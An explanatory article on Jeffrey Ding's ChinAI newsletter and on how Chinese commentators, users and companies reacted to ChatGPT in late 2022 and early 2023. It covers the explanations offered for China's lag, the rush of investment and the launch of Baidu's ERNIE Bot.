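# ChinAI Newsletter, December 2022 to March 2023: Chinese reactions to ChatGPT

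## What was the ChinAI newsletter, and how did China first meet ChatGPT?

ChinAI is an email newsletter of English translations of Chinese writing on artificial intelligence. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, started it in 2018 and has published it more or less weekly since, reaching issue #377 by October 12, 2026. The issues from December 2022 to March 2023 appeared while Chinese engineers, investors, journalists and officials were working out what to make of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022 and did not offer in China. People who couldn't read Chinese depended on a handful of translators, including Ding, to follow that discussion.

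### How ChinAI works

Ding started the newsletter as a graduate student. In *The Bostrom of China*, an early issue about an essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, he told readers that he was at Oxford, leading the work on China at the Future of Humanity Institute's Governance of AI Program. After 48 issues, he explained in MIT Technology Review that he translated because information flowed mostly one way. Most Chinese researchers can read English, he argued, and nearly every major Western result appears in Chinese immediately, while very little travels the other way. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) summarizes his argument. Ding also thought that Westerners had an inflated idea of what Chinese AI could do, which may have influenced what he chose to translate.

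Ding writes in the description of *ChinAI Newsletter* that journalists and China specialists have useful things to say, but that the people who know most about many of the questions it covers "are Chinese people themselves who are sharing their insights in Chinese". He therefore takes his texts from government departments, think tanks, the established press and "self-media", the Chinese term for accounts that individuals or small outfits run on platforms such as WeChat.

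Most issues center on one text, the feature translation. Ding told McKinsey, in a podcast interview shortly before the newsletter's third anniversary, that he usually picks an article, white paper or blog post he really enjoyed that week, translates all of it, digests it for English speakers and adds some reading recommendations. The email contains a note on the source, the main points and a link to a document with the translation. ChinAI's fourth-anniversary issue, #184, from 2022, is fairly typical. Its feature comes from Caijing ELaw, a WeChat account belonging to the business magazine Caijing. It is about programmers at big technology companies who reach 35 and find employers losing interest in them, and it doesn't discuss machine learning. Ding likes "slow news" and topics he calls unsexy.

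By that issue, ChinAI had just passed 10,000 subscribers, of whom a little over 180 paid. Everyone gets the same content, and those who pay keep it free for the rest. Ding compares this to how the *Guardian* and Wikipedia raise money.

*Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, a later ChinAI issue, gives one reason to use a human translator for this work even though software does it in seconds. The issue features an essay by a professional translator who had watched someone misread an English abstract. The abstract reported "limited evidence" that bilingual children are slower to learn to speak. In an academic paper, that phrase means the evidence is too thin to support the conclusion. Google Translate and ChatGPT both gave her the same misreading, that there was evidence with some limits.

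### What ChatGPT was

ChatGPT is a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text (Chinese writers usually just say "large model", 大模型). The first and most expensive stage of training is pre-training, which uses a huge body of general writing. The resulting system can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to answer questions. OpenAI trained it to do so through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in steps described on its launch page. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from the model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with training data from InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed instructions, and fine-tuned a first version of the chatbot on the mixture. It then took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked a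 chatbot reply at random, sampled several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as a person would. Finally, it used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization to adjust the chatbot so that its answers scored higher, and repeated this process several times.

ChatGPT was built on a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the chatbot's public release. This gap matters for the Chinese debate because Chinese laboratories had pre-trained large models of their own by then, and commentators had to decide which part of the method China was missing.

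*ChatGPT*, an article by Jiang and Li for the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, reported that the chatbot had over a million users within five days and that they were using it to write poems and television scripts and to debug code.

### Getting in from China

Officially, none of those users were in China. In *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*, Gordon (2023) wrote from Hong Kong in mid-January that OpenAI had not made ChatGPT available there or on the mainland, and that he was jealous of everyone who could use it. *OpenAI’s latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy*, Jiang's South China Morning Post story from the first week, reported that registration required a foreign phone number.

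It is less clear whether the Chinese government was also blocking access. In mid-February, Matsakis (2023), in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, described the chatbot as "technically blocked in China". Freedom House's *Beijing’s impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths* (2023) reported the same month that the Great Firewall, the state's filter on foreign websites, was not yet blocking it, and that the obstacle was the sign-up page, which refused Chinese phone numbers. Freedom House's account is more specific, and Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* partly supports it, reporting that OpenAI had never made the service accessible to the mainland. Matsakis does not say who was blocking the chatbot, so that account may conflict less with Freedom House's than it seems to.

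People in China had several ways around the restrictions on ChatGPT. ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*, a collection of translated posts from the first weeks, found the video site Bilibili full of tutorials on how to register, and WeChat full of mini-apps (small programs that run inside the messaging app) that let people question ChatGPT without an account. Others used a virtual private network or paid an offshore service by the prompt. Freedom House noted both the trade in paid workarounds and the copycats that appeared alongside it, which meant that people who bought "ChatGPT" inside WeChat could not always be sure they were using the real one.

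### What people did with it

Chinese users mostly played with ChatGPT at first. Jiang's users in the first week wanted haikus and emails. In the posts that ChinaTalk translated, one person asked for a third instalment of *Wolf Warrior*, a series of patriotic action films, with Joe Biden as the villain keeping the hero and his wife from flying home for the Chinese New Year. In ChatGPT's story, the couple got home in time for dumplings. Another person asked it to describe testing positive for Covid in the style of Lu Xun, the early twentieth-century Chinese satirist, and got a gloomy paragraph.

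The technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) was stricter and set it questions from Chinese primary schools. ChatGPT attributed the opening of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, perhaps the most famous novel in the language, to a different classic, and supplied reasons. It moved the ancestral home of the martial-arts novelist Jin Yong from Zhejiang to Hunan. Then came an old favourite of Chinese arithmetic lessons: a cage of chickens and rabbits has 35 heads and 94 feet, so how many are there of each? ChatGPT wrote down the two correct equations, went wrong in the algebra and arrived at 36 chickens and 4 rabbits, which makes forty heads. (There are 23 chickens and 12 rabbits.)

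Early users also asked ChatGPT about politics. Users of LIHKG, a Hong Kong forum, asked for the city's national anthem, at a time when its government was pressing sports bodies and Google over use of the wrong one. ChatGPT named "Hong Kong Victoria", a song that does not exist, and repeated the claim for two more rounds, until the user typed out the real history and it agreed. 夕小瑶的卖萌屋, a WeChat account on AI, asked in Chinese and English what would happen if China dropped its Covid controls. The Chinese answer predicted a new wave, more deaths and damage to the economy, while the English answer began with a boost to the economy before mentioning infections. The difference may not mean much, because the questions were worded differently (the Chinese one named "Zero Covid", the English one only "the COVID policy") and a chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next.

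People posted the exchanges they thought worth sharing, which favours the funny and the badly wrong. These posts show what caught the attention of Chinese users, but not how useful the chatbot was for everyday tasks such as drafting letters. By the end of January there were signs that people were using it for such tasks. Feng, in *ChatGPT users in China test AI chatbot’s limits*, found them producing stock analyses and smartphone reviews, and worrying about their jobs. Investors had noticed too. The share price of Hanwang Technology, a Shenzhen-listed language-technology firm, doubled in eight trading days, and that of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, rose 40 per cent in one day on the theory that its archive might make good training data.

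Some companies chose to build the American chatbot into their own products. Reuters' *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options* reports that the Beijing firm Kunlun Tech planned to put ChatGPT into its Opera browser, and that SleekFlow, a Hong Kong start-up, was adding it to the messaging tools it sells to clients around the world. Reuters also tried the chatbot on subjects sensitive on the mainland, including President Xi Jinping, and found that it did not avoid them, which a Chinese company could hardly allow in a product for its own public.

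What's on Weibo's *ChatGPT in China* describes many people on Chinese social media asking why nobody in China had made ChatGPT first.

### What ChinAI translated, and what that can show

Shortly before ChatGPT's release, Ding's newsletter ran a feature on the health codes on people's phones during the pandemic. CSET's *A Critique of Health Codes as the Digital Leviathan* (2022), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre whose work he had recommended, dates that issue, ChinAI #203, to November 14, 2022. Issue #232, on the origins of China's large models in the Beijing neighbourhood of Wudaokou, came out on August 7, 2023. Ding therefore published 29 issues in 38 weeks, which fits his description of the newsletter as "(sometimes) weekly". At that pace, he would have published about thirteen issues in the four months after ChatGPT's release, from roughly #205 to #218.

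*Forced to take the field* (差评君, 2023), one of the translations from those months, compares ChatGPT with a Chinese competitor, ERNIE Bot. Baidu, the company behind China's main search engine, unveiled ERNIE Bot on March 16, 2023. The next day, a presenter who goes by "Mr Bad Review" and had got an account through contacts posted a video of his tests. He compared the bot with the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

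The table is incomplete. It has a single row, and the date is that of the Chinese original.

| Date | Translated text | Kind of source | Point made |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 17, 2023 | 差评君, *Forced to take the field* (partial translation) | Video on Bilibili by a technology reviewer | GPT-4 beat ERNIE Bot in essentially every respect |

A translation like this is good evidence that somebody in China was making a given argument by this date, but very poor evidence of how many people agreed. Ding chooses articles he enjoyed reading, and he likes subjects that most people overlook. His readers also influence the selection, at least in "Around the Horn", his round-ups of articles that caught his eye. In *Around the Horn (21st episode)* and *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, both from later years, subscribers write in with the numbers of the articles that interest them. Their choices reflect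 the preferences of people who subscribe to an English newsletter about Chinese AI. Nobody in this process is trying to draw a representative sample of Chinese opinion, and Ding has never claimed to.

For example, someone who read only ChinAI would have seen a harsh review of ERNIE Bot but missed a more favorable one. On the day the video appeared, Zhang (2023) published a set of other Chinese trials in ChinaTalk, including one by Wu Xiaobo, a management professor at Zhejiang University, which found the bot's logic decent. The harsh review also fits Ding's old complaint that Westerners overrate Chinese AI, which is a reason for some care but hardly proof of a slant. Ding didn't dismiss Baidu, either. When the company first announced the bot, he told The China Project, for *Baidu launches Ernie Bot amid ChatGPT hype*, that it was the expected next step in years of work on language models.

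Ding heads these documents with a notice that the translations are informal and unofficial. His full transcription of the video stops at 5:15 out of 9:48, where the presenter wonders aloud whether ERNIE Bot might at least be good at mathematics, and resumes only for a one-sentence conclusion. The Chinese wording of the first test question has 近期结婚, "recent marriage", which should be 近亲结婚, "marriage between close relatives". The two sound nearly alike, so this is probably a typo by Ding or the people who made the video. Readers can catch it because Ding prints the Chinese beside the English and links to the original, while most journalists who quote Chinese sources do neither.

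ChinaTalk and Pekingnology were translating the same debate as ChinAI. ChinaTalk tends to combine short extracts from many sources in one post, including social media jokes and business-press interviews with AI researchers. Some of its posts, such as *China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023), are for paying subscribers. ChinAI instead presents one text at length, free to all readers. Pekingnology challenges its material more, and found that at least one Chinese journal article on ChatGPT relied on false information.

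## Why did Chinese commentators think China had no ChatGPT of its own?

### What China had already built

Chinese laboratories had already been building large models for two years when people on Chinese social media asked why nobody in China had made ChatGPT first. Some of these models had more parameters (the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns) than GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. Ding was surveying the field at the time. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 Chinese models released between December 2020 and November 2022. Ding and Xiao chose the models they considered most significant by size and by the computation used in training. They read the papers and the online discussion, and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. Several of the 26 are image or video models rather than language models.

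The table compares five of them with GPT-3. The last column is in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. All the figures come from Ding and Xiao, though the M6-10T figure and the lower ERNIE 3.0 Titan figure are converted from their totals.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Training computation |
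|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,650 |
| PLUG | Alibaba | April 2021 | 27 billion | 427 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | 796 |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | October 2021 | 10 trillion | about 64 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | 4,095 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 260 billion | 3,634 or about 490 |

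Parameter counts made the Chinese models look stronger than they were. M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used less than 2 per cent of the computation in training, partly because its design runs only a small part of the network on any given piece of text. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about a fifth of GPT-3's computation. Alibaba planned to train PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35. Yuan 1.0 matched GPT-3's computation seventeen months later. An estimate by Baidu's researchers suggests that ERNIE 3.0 Titan did too, but the survey's own table implies less than a seventh of that amount, and the survey doesn't explain the difference.

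English-language reports partly misunderstood WuDao 2.0, the most famous Chinese model of the period. They described it as a single system with 1.75 trillion parameters that could do everything from writing to protein folding, but it was a family of separate models from the government-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model.

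Still, they concluded that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. An English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, a standard test of English comprehension. Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and founder of an AI mental-health start-up, thought such tests measured the wrong thing, which would help explain why China had no ChatGPT despite these results. In an interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said that InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, looked unimpressive on academic benchmarks and might even be a step backwards, but that the data from real users was amazing. A laboratory that judged its progress by benchmarks could therefore score near the top without noticing what it lacked.

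China mainly lacked the later stage of training, in which people's ratings teach a model to converse. Li Di, the chief executive of Xiaoice, a chatbot company that began inside Microsoft, made a similar point to National Business Daily in December 2022. He said that ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of an earlier model rather than a new generation, and that it proved new training methods on top of a large model could improve conversation. He attributed OpenAI's lead to its exclusive focus on language models and thought others could build up the same experience.

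Very few members of the public could try the Chinese models. In January 2023, Ding and Xiao found only four that were publicly accessible: Yuan 1.0, BAAI's WuDao platform, Baidu's Wenxin platform and GLM-130B, which BAAI built with Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu. Yuan and GLM-130B required applicants to describe their background and why they wanted to use the model.

Matsakis reported that Chinese models usually followed American ones by one to two years, and Yuan 1.0 fits that pattern. On that schedule, a Chinese ChatGPT would have been due between late 2023 and late 2024, so its absence in February 2023 hardly needed the many special explanations that Chinese commentators offered.

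### Too little good Chinese text

He Baohong, an AI expert at the state-backed think tank CAICT, told the Shanghai news outlet The Paper that language put China's AI companies at a disadvantage, starting with the training data available to them. Trivium China's *The future of China's AI chatbots* (2023) summarized the interview the next day. Ding held a similar view, telling The China Project that "there are simply fewer high quality texts out there to train from." He added that researchers in China had made the same point and that much of the best academic literature is in English.

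The angriest explanation came from Xiao Fang, a reporter at Jiemian, whose article Zhang translated in part. Xiao wrote that Baidu's Plato, an earlier conversational model, seemed possessed by an internet troll, and agreed with the online joke that Baidu had trained it on comments from Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site. Xiao argued that Baidu, ByteDance and their competitors had spent a decade rewarding whatever killed time and brought in revenue, and had walled off their content from each other. Even contract templates were behind paywalls, so Xiao doubted that a Chinese chatbot could learn to write an email.

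Xiao's article also supplied a statistic that others repeated. In 2021, English accounted for 60.4% of the world's top 10 million websites and Chinese for 1.4%, although the two languages had comparable numbers of users online. Xiao had heard this from an unnamed Peking University professor at a media event. Even if the figures are right, they count websites, so a one-page site counts as much as one with a million pages. They also leave out most of what Chinese people write inside apps. Xiao's complaint about walled-off platforms suggests that plenty of Chinese text existed but AI companies had trouble getting access to it, which is a more fixable problem than a shortage of text.

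Laboratories did obtain a good deal of training text. BAAI's WuDaoCorpora contained 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English. Inspur complained about "the lack of a prior high-quality Chinese-language corpus" when it announced its Yuan model, but then trained it on 5 terabytes, according to the report quoted in Language Log's *The implications of Chinese for AI development, part 2*. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, saw Chinese as an advantage for his company, which had years of search data in the language. Pekingnology carried his argument, though Li had a commercial interest in making it because he was about to launch a product.

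A finding from OpenAI is stronger evidence against the data argument. In February 2023 Jan Leike, who worked on alignment there, wrote that the InstructGPT models had learned to follow instructions in other languages although OpenAI had tuned them almost exclusively on English, and that nobody knew why. Zhang's post reproduces his remark. OpenAI's models had already been trained on some Chinese text during pre-training, before this tuning, so the finding doesn't show that a model can learn Chinese without any. But it means that a company didn't need a huge stock of Chinese conversations to build a chatbot that conversed in Chinese. Chinese laboratories could also pre-train on English, and GLM-130B was already bilingual.

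ChatGPT itself was the best counterexample to the argument that China lacked such a chatbot because Chinese text was scarce. It came from a company with no particular access to Chinese text, yet it could write faultless official Chinese. On February 16, a screenshot of a fake government notice written by ChatGPT spread among residents of Hangzhou, announcing that the city would lift its license-plate restrictions on driving from March 1. Zhidongxi's questions had shown that ChatGPT was much weaker on Chinese literature, so scarce text may well explain some kinds of error, but it can't explain why the better Chinese-speaking chatbot was American.

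### Chips and cost

Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in late 2022, and Gordon brought the rules into his account of the new "arms race". The dependence was real. Only three of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's survey came with an explicit statement that their developers had done without chips from the American company Nvidia. The exceptions used Huawei's Ascend processors or, in one case, a Chinese supercomputer with rather dated chips. (Some developers didn't name their hardware, so the true number could be higher.)

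The timing of the export rules makes them a weak explanation for the missing chatbot, though. OpenAI finished training ChatGPT's underlying model in early 2022, months before the rules existed, when Chinese companies could still buy the same Nvidia chips. Even in February 2023, industry insiders told The China Project that the controls were not yet causing concern because of stockpiles and workarounds. Ding thought the difficulty would come later, and called it "an open question" whether Baidu and others could absorb the cost of using more of Huawei's less efficient chips. He was also critical of the policy, and in ChinAI #233, from August 2023, he repeated his argument from the fall 2022 debate over the chip ban that the United States gains more by promoting its own technology than by protecting it.

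A looser version of the argument, that Chinese developers had less computing power or less money to spend on it, holds up better. Ding and Xiao cite PLUG and PanGu-α as models whose performance suffered from limited computation. Ren Bobing of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures conceded a gap with the US in computing power in China Daily's *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China* (2023), and Zhou Ming, who ran the language-model company Longboat, also cited the cost of labor. Jiang and Feng reported in *ChatGPT has grabbed headlines but developing a Chinese competitor will face censorship* that a popular chatbot could cost millions of dollars a day to run. Baidu and Alibaba could have found that kind of money, which raises the question of why they hadn't wanted to.

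### Firms in a hurry

Xiao thought Chinese internet companies were too busy competing with each other to build a ChatGPT. In Xiao's account, China's mobile internet boom owed little to new technology. Companies grew by filling gaps that older businesses had left in payments, credit and entertainment, and when no gaps remained, they moved into each other's markets. Tencent went into short video, and Douyin (the Chinese TikTok) went into shopping and takeaway. Graduates of famous universities worked on keeping users scrolling. Even companies that wanted to do serious research had to join this competition.

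Some commentators blamed investors. An interviewee in TechNode's *Why does China need its own version of ChatGPT* (2023) said that large models cost a great deal and pay back slowly, so only a few big internet companies had invested in them, and only limited sums. Yin Qi, co-founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, told China Daily that the US had more money for pure technological innovation, while Chinese AI companies were still under pressure to commercialize quickly. The complaint was common enough that it is probably at least partly true, though people in the AI business have reasons to say that investors should be more patient.

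Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, pointed out a weakness in Xiao's article in a bracketed comment. An early Facebook employee had famously made the same complaint about Silicon Valley, that the best minds of his generation were working out how to make people click on ads. If American firms had this problem too, it can't explain the difference between the two countries unless it was worse in China, or unless the US also had room for an unusual organization like OpenAI. The survey shows that China had at least some room for such work. Alibaba and Baidu between them were involved in more than a third of the 26 models. BAAI, Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng Lab had government sponsors, and BAAI was openly pursuing artificial general intelligence. Li Di's point about focus may be closer to the truth, since China's money for large models was spread across many projects, several of which aimed to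 set size records.

Others blamed the political climate. In the New York Times column *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT*, Yuan (2023) recalled that China had once seemed about to challenge American dominance in AI, with abundant data, eager entrepreneurs, skilled scientists and supportive policies, but wrote that by 2023 it had fallen far behind. *China Chases Chatbots*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the government's 2021 crackdown on technology companies among the obstacles. The release dates in the survey only partly support this explanation. Of its 26 models, 18 came out in 2021, during the crackdown, and only seven in 2022, four of which made images or video. The sample is too small to show whether Chinese developers became more cautious or followed the fashion for image generators.

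### Depending on closed American models

Huang Minlie's explanation had more to do with access. OpenAI kept its main model closed and sold its use through an API, which lets other companies' software send the model requests. He told the technology publication TMTPost that Chinese developers would struggle to do much with it as long as this continued. "It's already a bottleneck, so why aren't we doing it?" he asked, in ChinaTalk's translation. In an earlier video, which Ding and Xiao cite, an expert at BAAI had gone further and warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade".

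This is a good reason for China to build a model, but it doesn't explain well why China hadn't already built one. OpenAI's model was just as closed to Google. OpenAI had also publicly described its training steps, so competitors could know how the model was trained without having the model itself.

Huang's second, more worrying idea was that users generate data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users, so the leader stays ahead. On this view, each month without a public Chinese chatbot would make it harder for China to catch up. Li Di, who expected others to be able to repeat OpenAI's experience, in effect disagreed.

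### Censorship

Foreign reporters tended to cite censorship first, and their best argument was that it discourages public testing, an important way of improving a model. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023) pointed out that nobody can completely control what a language model will produce, which makes a public test risky in China. ChatYuan, a Chinese chatbot, was suspended after only days. By contrast, ChatGPT had over 100 million users supplying data within three months. In an AFP report published by The Star as *Chip war and censorship hobble Chinese tech giants in chatbot race* (2023), the lawyer Lauren Hurcombe said that restrictions on the Chinese internet left companies with "significantly less data resources" than Western competitors had.

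Ding was unconvinced that censorship set China apart. "ChatGPT also employs censorship," he told The Wire China. In emailed answers to the South China Morning Post, which Communications Today reprinted, he said that OpenAI had trained its chatbot not to discuss sensitive topics, including political and religious ones, and that Chinese companies would probably use similar tactics. He seems right about the engineering, since a model can be trained to refuse one subject in the same way as another. But the comparison understates the risk to a Chinese company, which can lose its product if its chatbot misbehaves, whereas OpenAI suffers some embarrassment.

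The argument about user data also doesn't explain why China had no ChatGPT, because OpenAI built the first version with its own trainers, before the public had seen it. A Chinese company could have done that in private. Censorship gave companies a reason to hesitate over releasing a chatbot, and perhaps to think it wasn't worth the trouble, but it didn't prevent them from making one. When Baidu did start, it was in a rush. In *Baidu launches ChatGPT service but no one likes it*, an analyst told The China Project that the company had hoped to do in a few months the fine-tuning that took OpenAI much longer.

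### How the explanations have fared

On December 25, 2024, just over two years after ChatGPT's release, Willison (2024) noted in *Simon Willison's Weblog* that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put its DeepSeek-V3 model online without an announcement. It had 685 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest model Meta had released. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step, and let anyone download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). R1 performed about as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. As of late 2026, the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months.

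The data argument has held up poorly. China's internet did not fundamentally change in the meantime, and the share of websites in Chinese proved a poor predictor of what Chinese laboratories could build.

Xiao and Yin were partly right. DeepSeek is an arm of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which could pay for research without asking venture investors to wait, and DeepSeek got ahead of internet companies with far more users. That fits their diagnosis of what was wrong with those companies. It also shows that the problem was never with China as a whole. Huang's loop proved weaker than he feared, since DeepSeek got ahead despite starting with hardly any users.

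Computing power was a weak explanation in 2023 and has become a much better one. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is working around its shortage of computing power, partly through open models. Ding's coverage of DeepSeek's V4 in ChinAI #356 (April 2026) includes a table of the techniques that different companies have devised to save computation and memory when a model reads long texts. The shortage pushed Chinese engineers to make their models more efficient, but it is hard to know how much further they would have got with more chips.

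Chinese models improved even though censorship remained. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three of the main Chinese chatbots rivaled ChatGPT in technical skill, but that none would provide information about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention in 2017. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* reports a similar test, in which the leading Chinese models came close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger the controls. Censorship does delay companies, however. An employee of a Hangzhou firm, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, said a team from the internet regulator audited its model in the firm's conference room. The firm failed without a clear reason, asked its peers what to change, and passed on the second try, after months.

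Of these explanations, dependence on American models is the one people still argue about, though in a different form from the one Huang had in mind. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case OpenAI's. Distillation gives companies good training text when they are short of it. If the accusation is right, distillation may also partly explain why the language disadvantage He Baohong described mattered so little, though nobody outside the companies can say how much.

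## Who rushed to build a Chinese ChatGPT, and how good was Baidu's ERNIE Bot?

### Plans and working products

On January 30, 2023, Reuters and Bloomberg, each citing one unnamed source, reported that Baidu was developing its own ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal soon followed, as Pekingnology recounts. Baidu confirmed the project on February 7 and said it would finish testing ERNIE Bot internally in March. Its Hong Kong shares rose 15.3 per cent that day, according to Reuters' *Baidu to finish testing ChatGPT-style project 'Ernie Bot' in March; stocks rally* (2023).

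Other companies commented within days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking the Race to Develop Generative AI Technologies in China*, from mid-February, covers ten companies, of which only Baidu had given a month for its chatbot. Some of the other entries have little substance. Huawei had patented a way of detecting what users do in a conversation with a computer. ByteDance's comment came from its virtual-reality headset subsidiary, which had no explicit plans for a competitor to ChatGPT. Tencent was doing "relevant research" and removing unauthorized ChatGPT copies from WeChat.

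Even a company with a large model didn't necessarily have a chatbot. Inspur's Yuan 1.0 had matched GPT-3's training computation in 2021, but on February 20 Inspur admitted that the model was not ready for mass deployment and performed worse than ChatGPT, as TechNode (2023) reported.

Entrepreneurs followed. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced on February 13 that he would put $50 million into a Chinese OpenAI. According to TechNode (2023), he would take 25 per cent of the company and leave the rest for researchers he hoped to hire. These terms valued the company at $200 million, though it had no product. Wang said a "top VC" had pledged another $230 million. He also wrote that he did not understand AI and was trying to learn. Until recently, his social media signature had been "learning crypto". A month later his start-up, Light Year, agreed to buy OneFlow,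 which makes software for training neural networks. Caixin's *Chinese Internet Giants, AI Startups Rush to Jump on ChatGPT Bandwagon* (2023) presented the two moves as signs of a gold rush.

That spring, TechNode compiled a list of new founders that included Jia Yangqing, who had resigned as a vice president of Alibaba, and Zhou Bowen, who used to run JD.com's cloud and AI unit. Zhou advertised for staff on February 26 and three days later announced hundreds of millions of yuan in funding. The best-known founder on the list, former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, told China Daily that his Project AI 2.0 would go far beyond "a Chinese version of ChatGPT" and become a global company with its own platform and productivity software.

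The table compares what each company or founder announced with what they had at the time. The April 10 and 11 entries come from Gordon (2023), *Beijing state media warns against ‘excessive hype’ around A.I*.

| Date in 2023 | Who | Announcement | What existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Baidu | ERNIE Bot, due in March | A chatbot in internal testing |
| February 8 | Alibaba | A ChatGPT-style tool | A chatbot in internal testing |
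| By mid-February | JD.com | ChatJD, for retail, finance and other sectors | An older language model to build it on |
| By mid-February | 360 | A demonstration version "as soon as possible" | A productivity tool for its own staff |
| By mid-February | Tencent | Research | No planned product |
| February 13 | Wang Huiwen | A Chinese OpenAI | Money and a registered company |
| By early April | Kai-Fu Lee | Project AI 2.0 | Plans, and engineers said to be interested |
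| March 16 | Baidu | Launch of ERNIE Bot | A working chatbot, by invitation |
| April 10 | SenseTime | SenseNova | A chatbot its chief executive demonstrated |
| April 11 | Alibaba | Tongyi Qianwen | A test version for business clients |

### The share-price surge

Investors bought into listed companies before there were products to sell. By February 8, shares in Beijing Haitian Ruisheng had risen 217 per cent since the start of the year and those in the computer-vision company CloudWalk 128 per cent, according to Reuters' *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (2023). Regulators asked some of the companies to explain themselves. Haitian Ruisheng replied that its ChatGPT-style products earned no revenue, that it had no relationship with OpenAI and that it expected its 2022 profit to fall by about half. 360 said it did not know when it could sell such products.

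On February 9 the state-backed Securities Times ran a front-page editorial against speculation, recalling earlier crazes for 5G, virtual reality and anti-virus garments. Prices fell that day, but by April CloudWalk's shares had reached a record high. On April 10 the Economic Daily, another state newspaper, wrote that the sector had "signs of a valuation bubble" and that many of its companies had made little progress with the technology. It asked regulators to act against manipulation. CloudWalk then fell by as much as 19 per cent and 360 by 10 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *China AI Stocks Sink on Call for Beijing to Rein In Bubble* (2023).

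Venture capitalists talked just as excitedly but were slower to invest. In *Fear of missing what?*, the Jiemian reporter Li described investors flying around the country to look at start-ups, but counted eight completed deals so far in 2023, against 34 in all of 2022. Since those eight deals came in two or three months, funding had probably held steady or risen a little, but it hadn't surged as share prices had. One fund manager said a single investment in a large-model company required hundreds of millions of dollars, too much for most funds.

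### The launch of ERNIE Bot

Baidu's staff had doubts about the launch date. Slashdot's *Baidu Scrambles To Ready China's First ChatGPT Equivalent Ahead of Launch* quotes a March 9 Wall Street Journal report describing hundreds of people working around the clock on a chatbot that still struggled with some basic functions a week before launch. The underlying model was still in training. Baidu had asked other teams to lend staff and powerful chips, which Chinese companies could no longer buy. Some employees told the Journal they had been selling their Baidu shares, and Zhang (2023) repeated this detail for ChinaTalk's readers in *Countdown to ERNIE*.

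Zhang also translated a WeChat writer known as Boss Fei, who predicted that "ERNIE is going to be an idiot". As evidence, he cited Baidu's image generator, which had responded to a request for a patriotic cat by drawing one in front of an American flag. Baidu then banned the word "patriotism". Boss Fei concluded that Baidu had trained its models mainly for drawing and was now rushing to add conversation. This doesn't follow, since ERNIE began as a language model and Baidu had released PLATO-XL, a large dialogue model, in 2021. But he was right that the company was in a hurry, and he thought this made commercial sense because even a mediocre chatbot would be ahead of every other Chinese company's.

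Several experts were much more positive. Yu Guoming of Beijing Normal University and Hu Yong of Peking University both credited Baidu with "comprehensive advantages" in China and globally, in remarks that Pekingnology translated. An analyst at China International Capital Corporation used almost the same phrase in one of Zhang's extracts. The similar wording suggests that all three had been reading the same Baidu material, so their opinions may not be independent.

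On March 16, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented ERNIE Bot in Beijing through slides and prerecorded clips, in which the bot wrote a poem, named a company and summarized a science-fiction novel. He blamed "time constraints" for the lack of a live demonstration, The China Project reported. The clips covered literary writing, business writing, mathematics, understanding of Chinese culture, and producing images, audio and video. Only the first three abilities would be available initially, according to DIGITIMES.

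Robin Li said that ERNIE Bot was close to ChatGPT or even GPT-4, but also that it was "not perfect yet" and that he was launching it "because the market demands it". *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) quotes a Shenzhen fund manager who had seen only PowerPoints.

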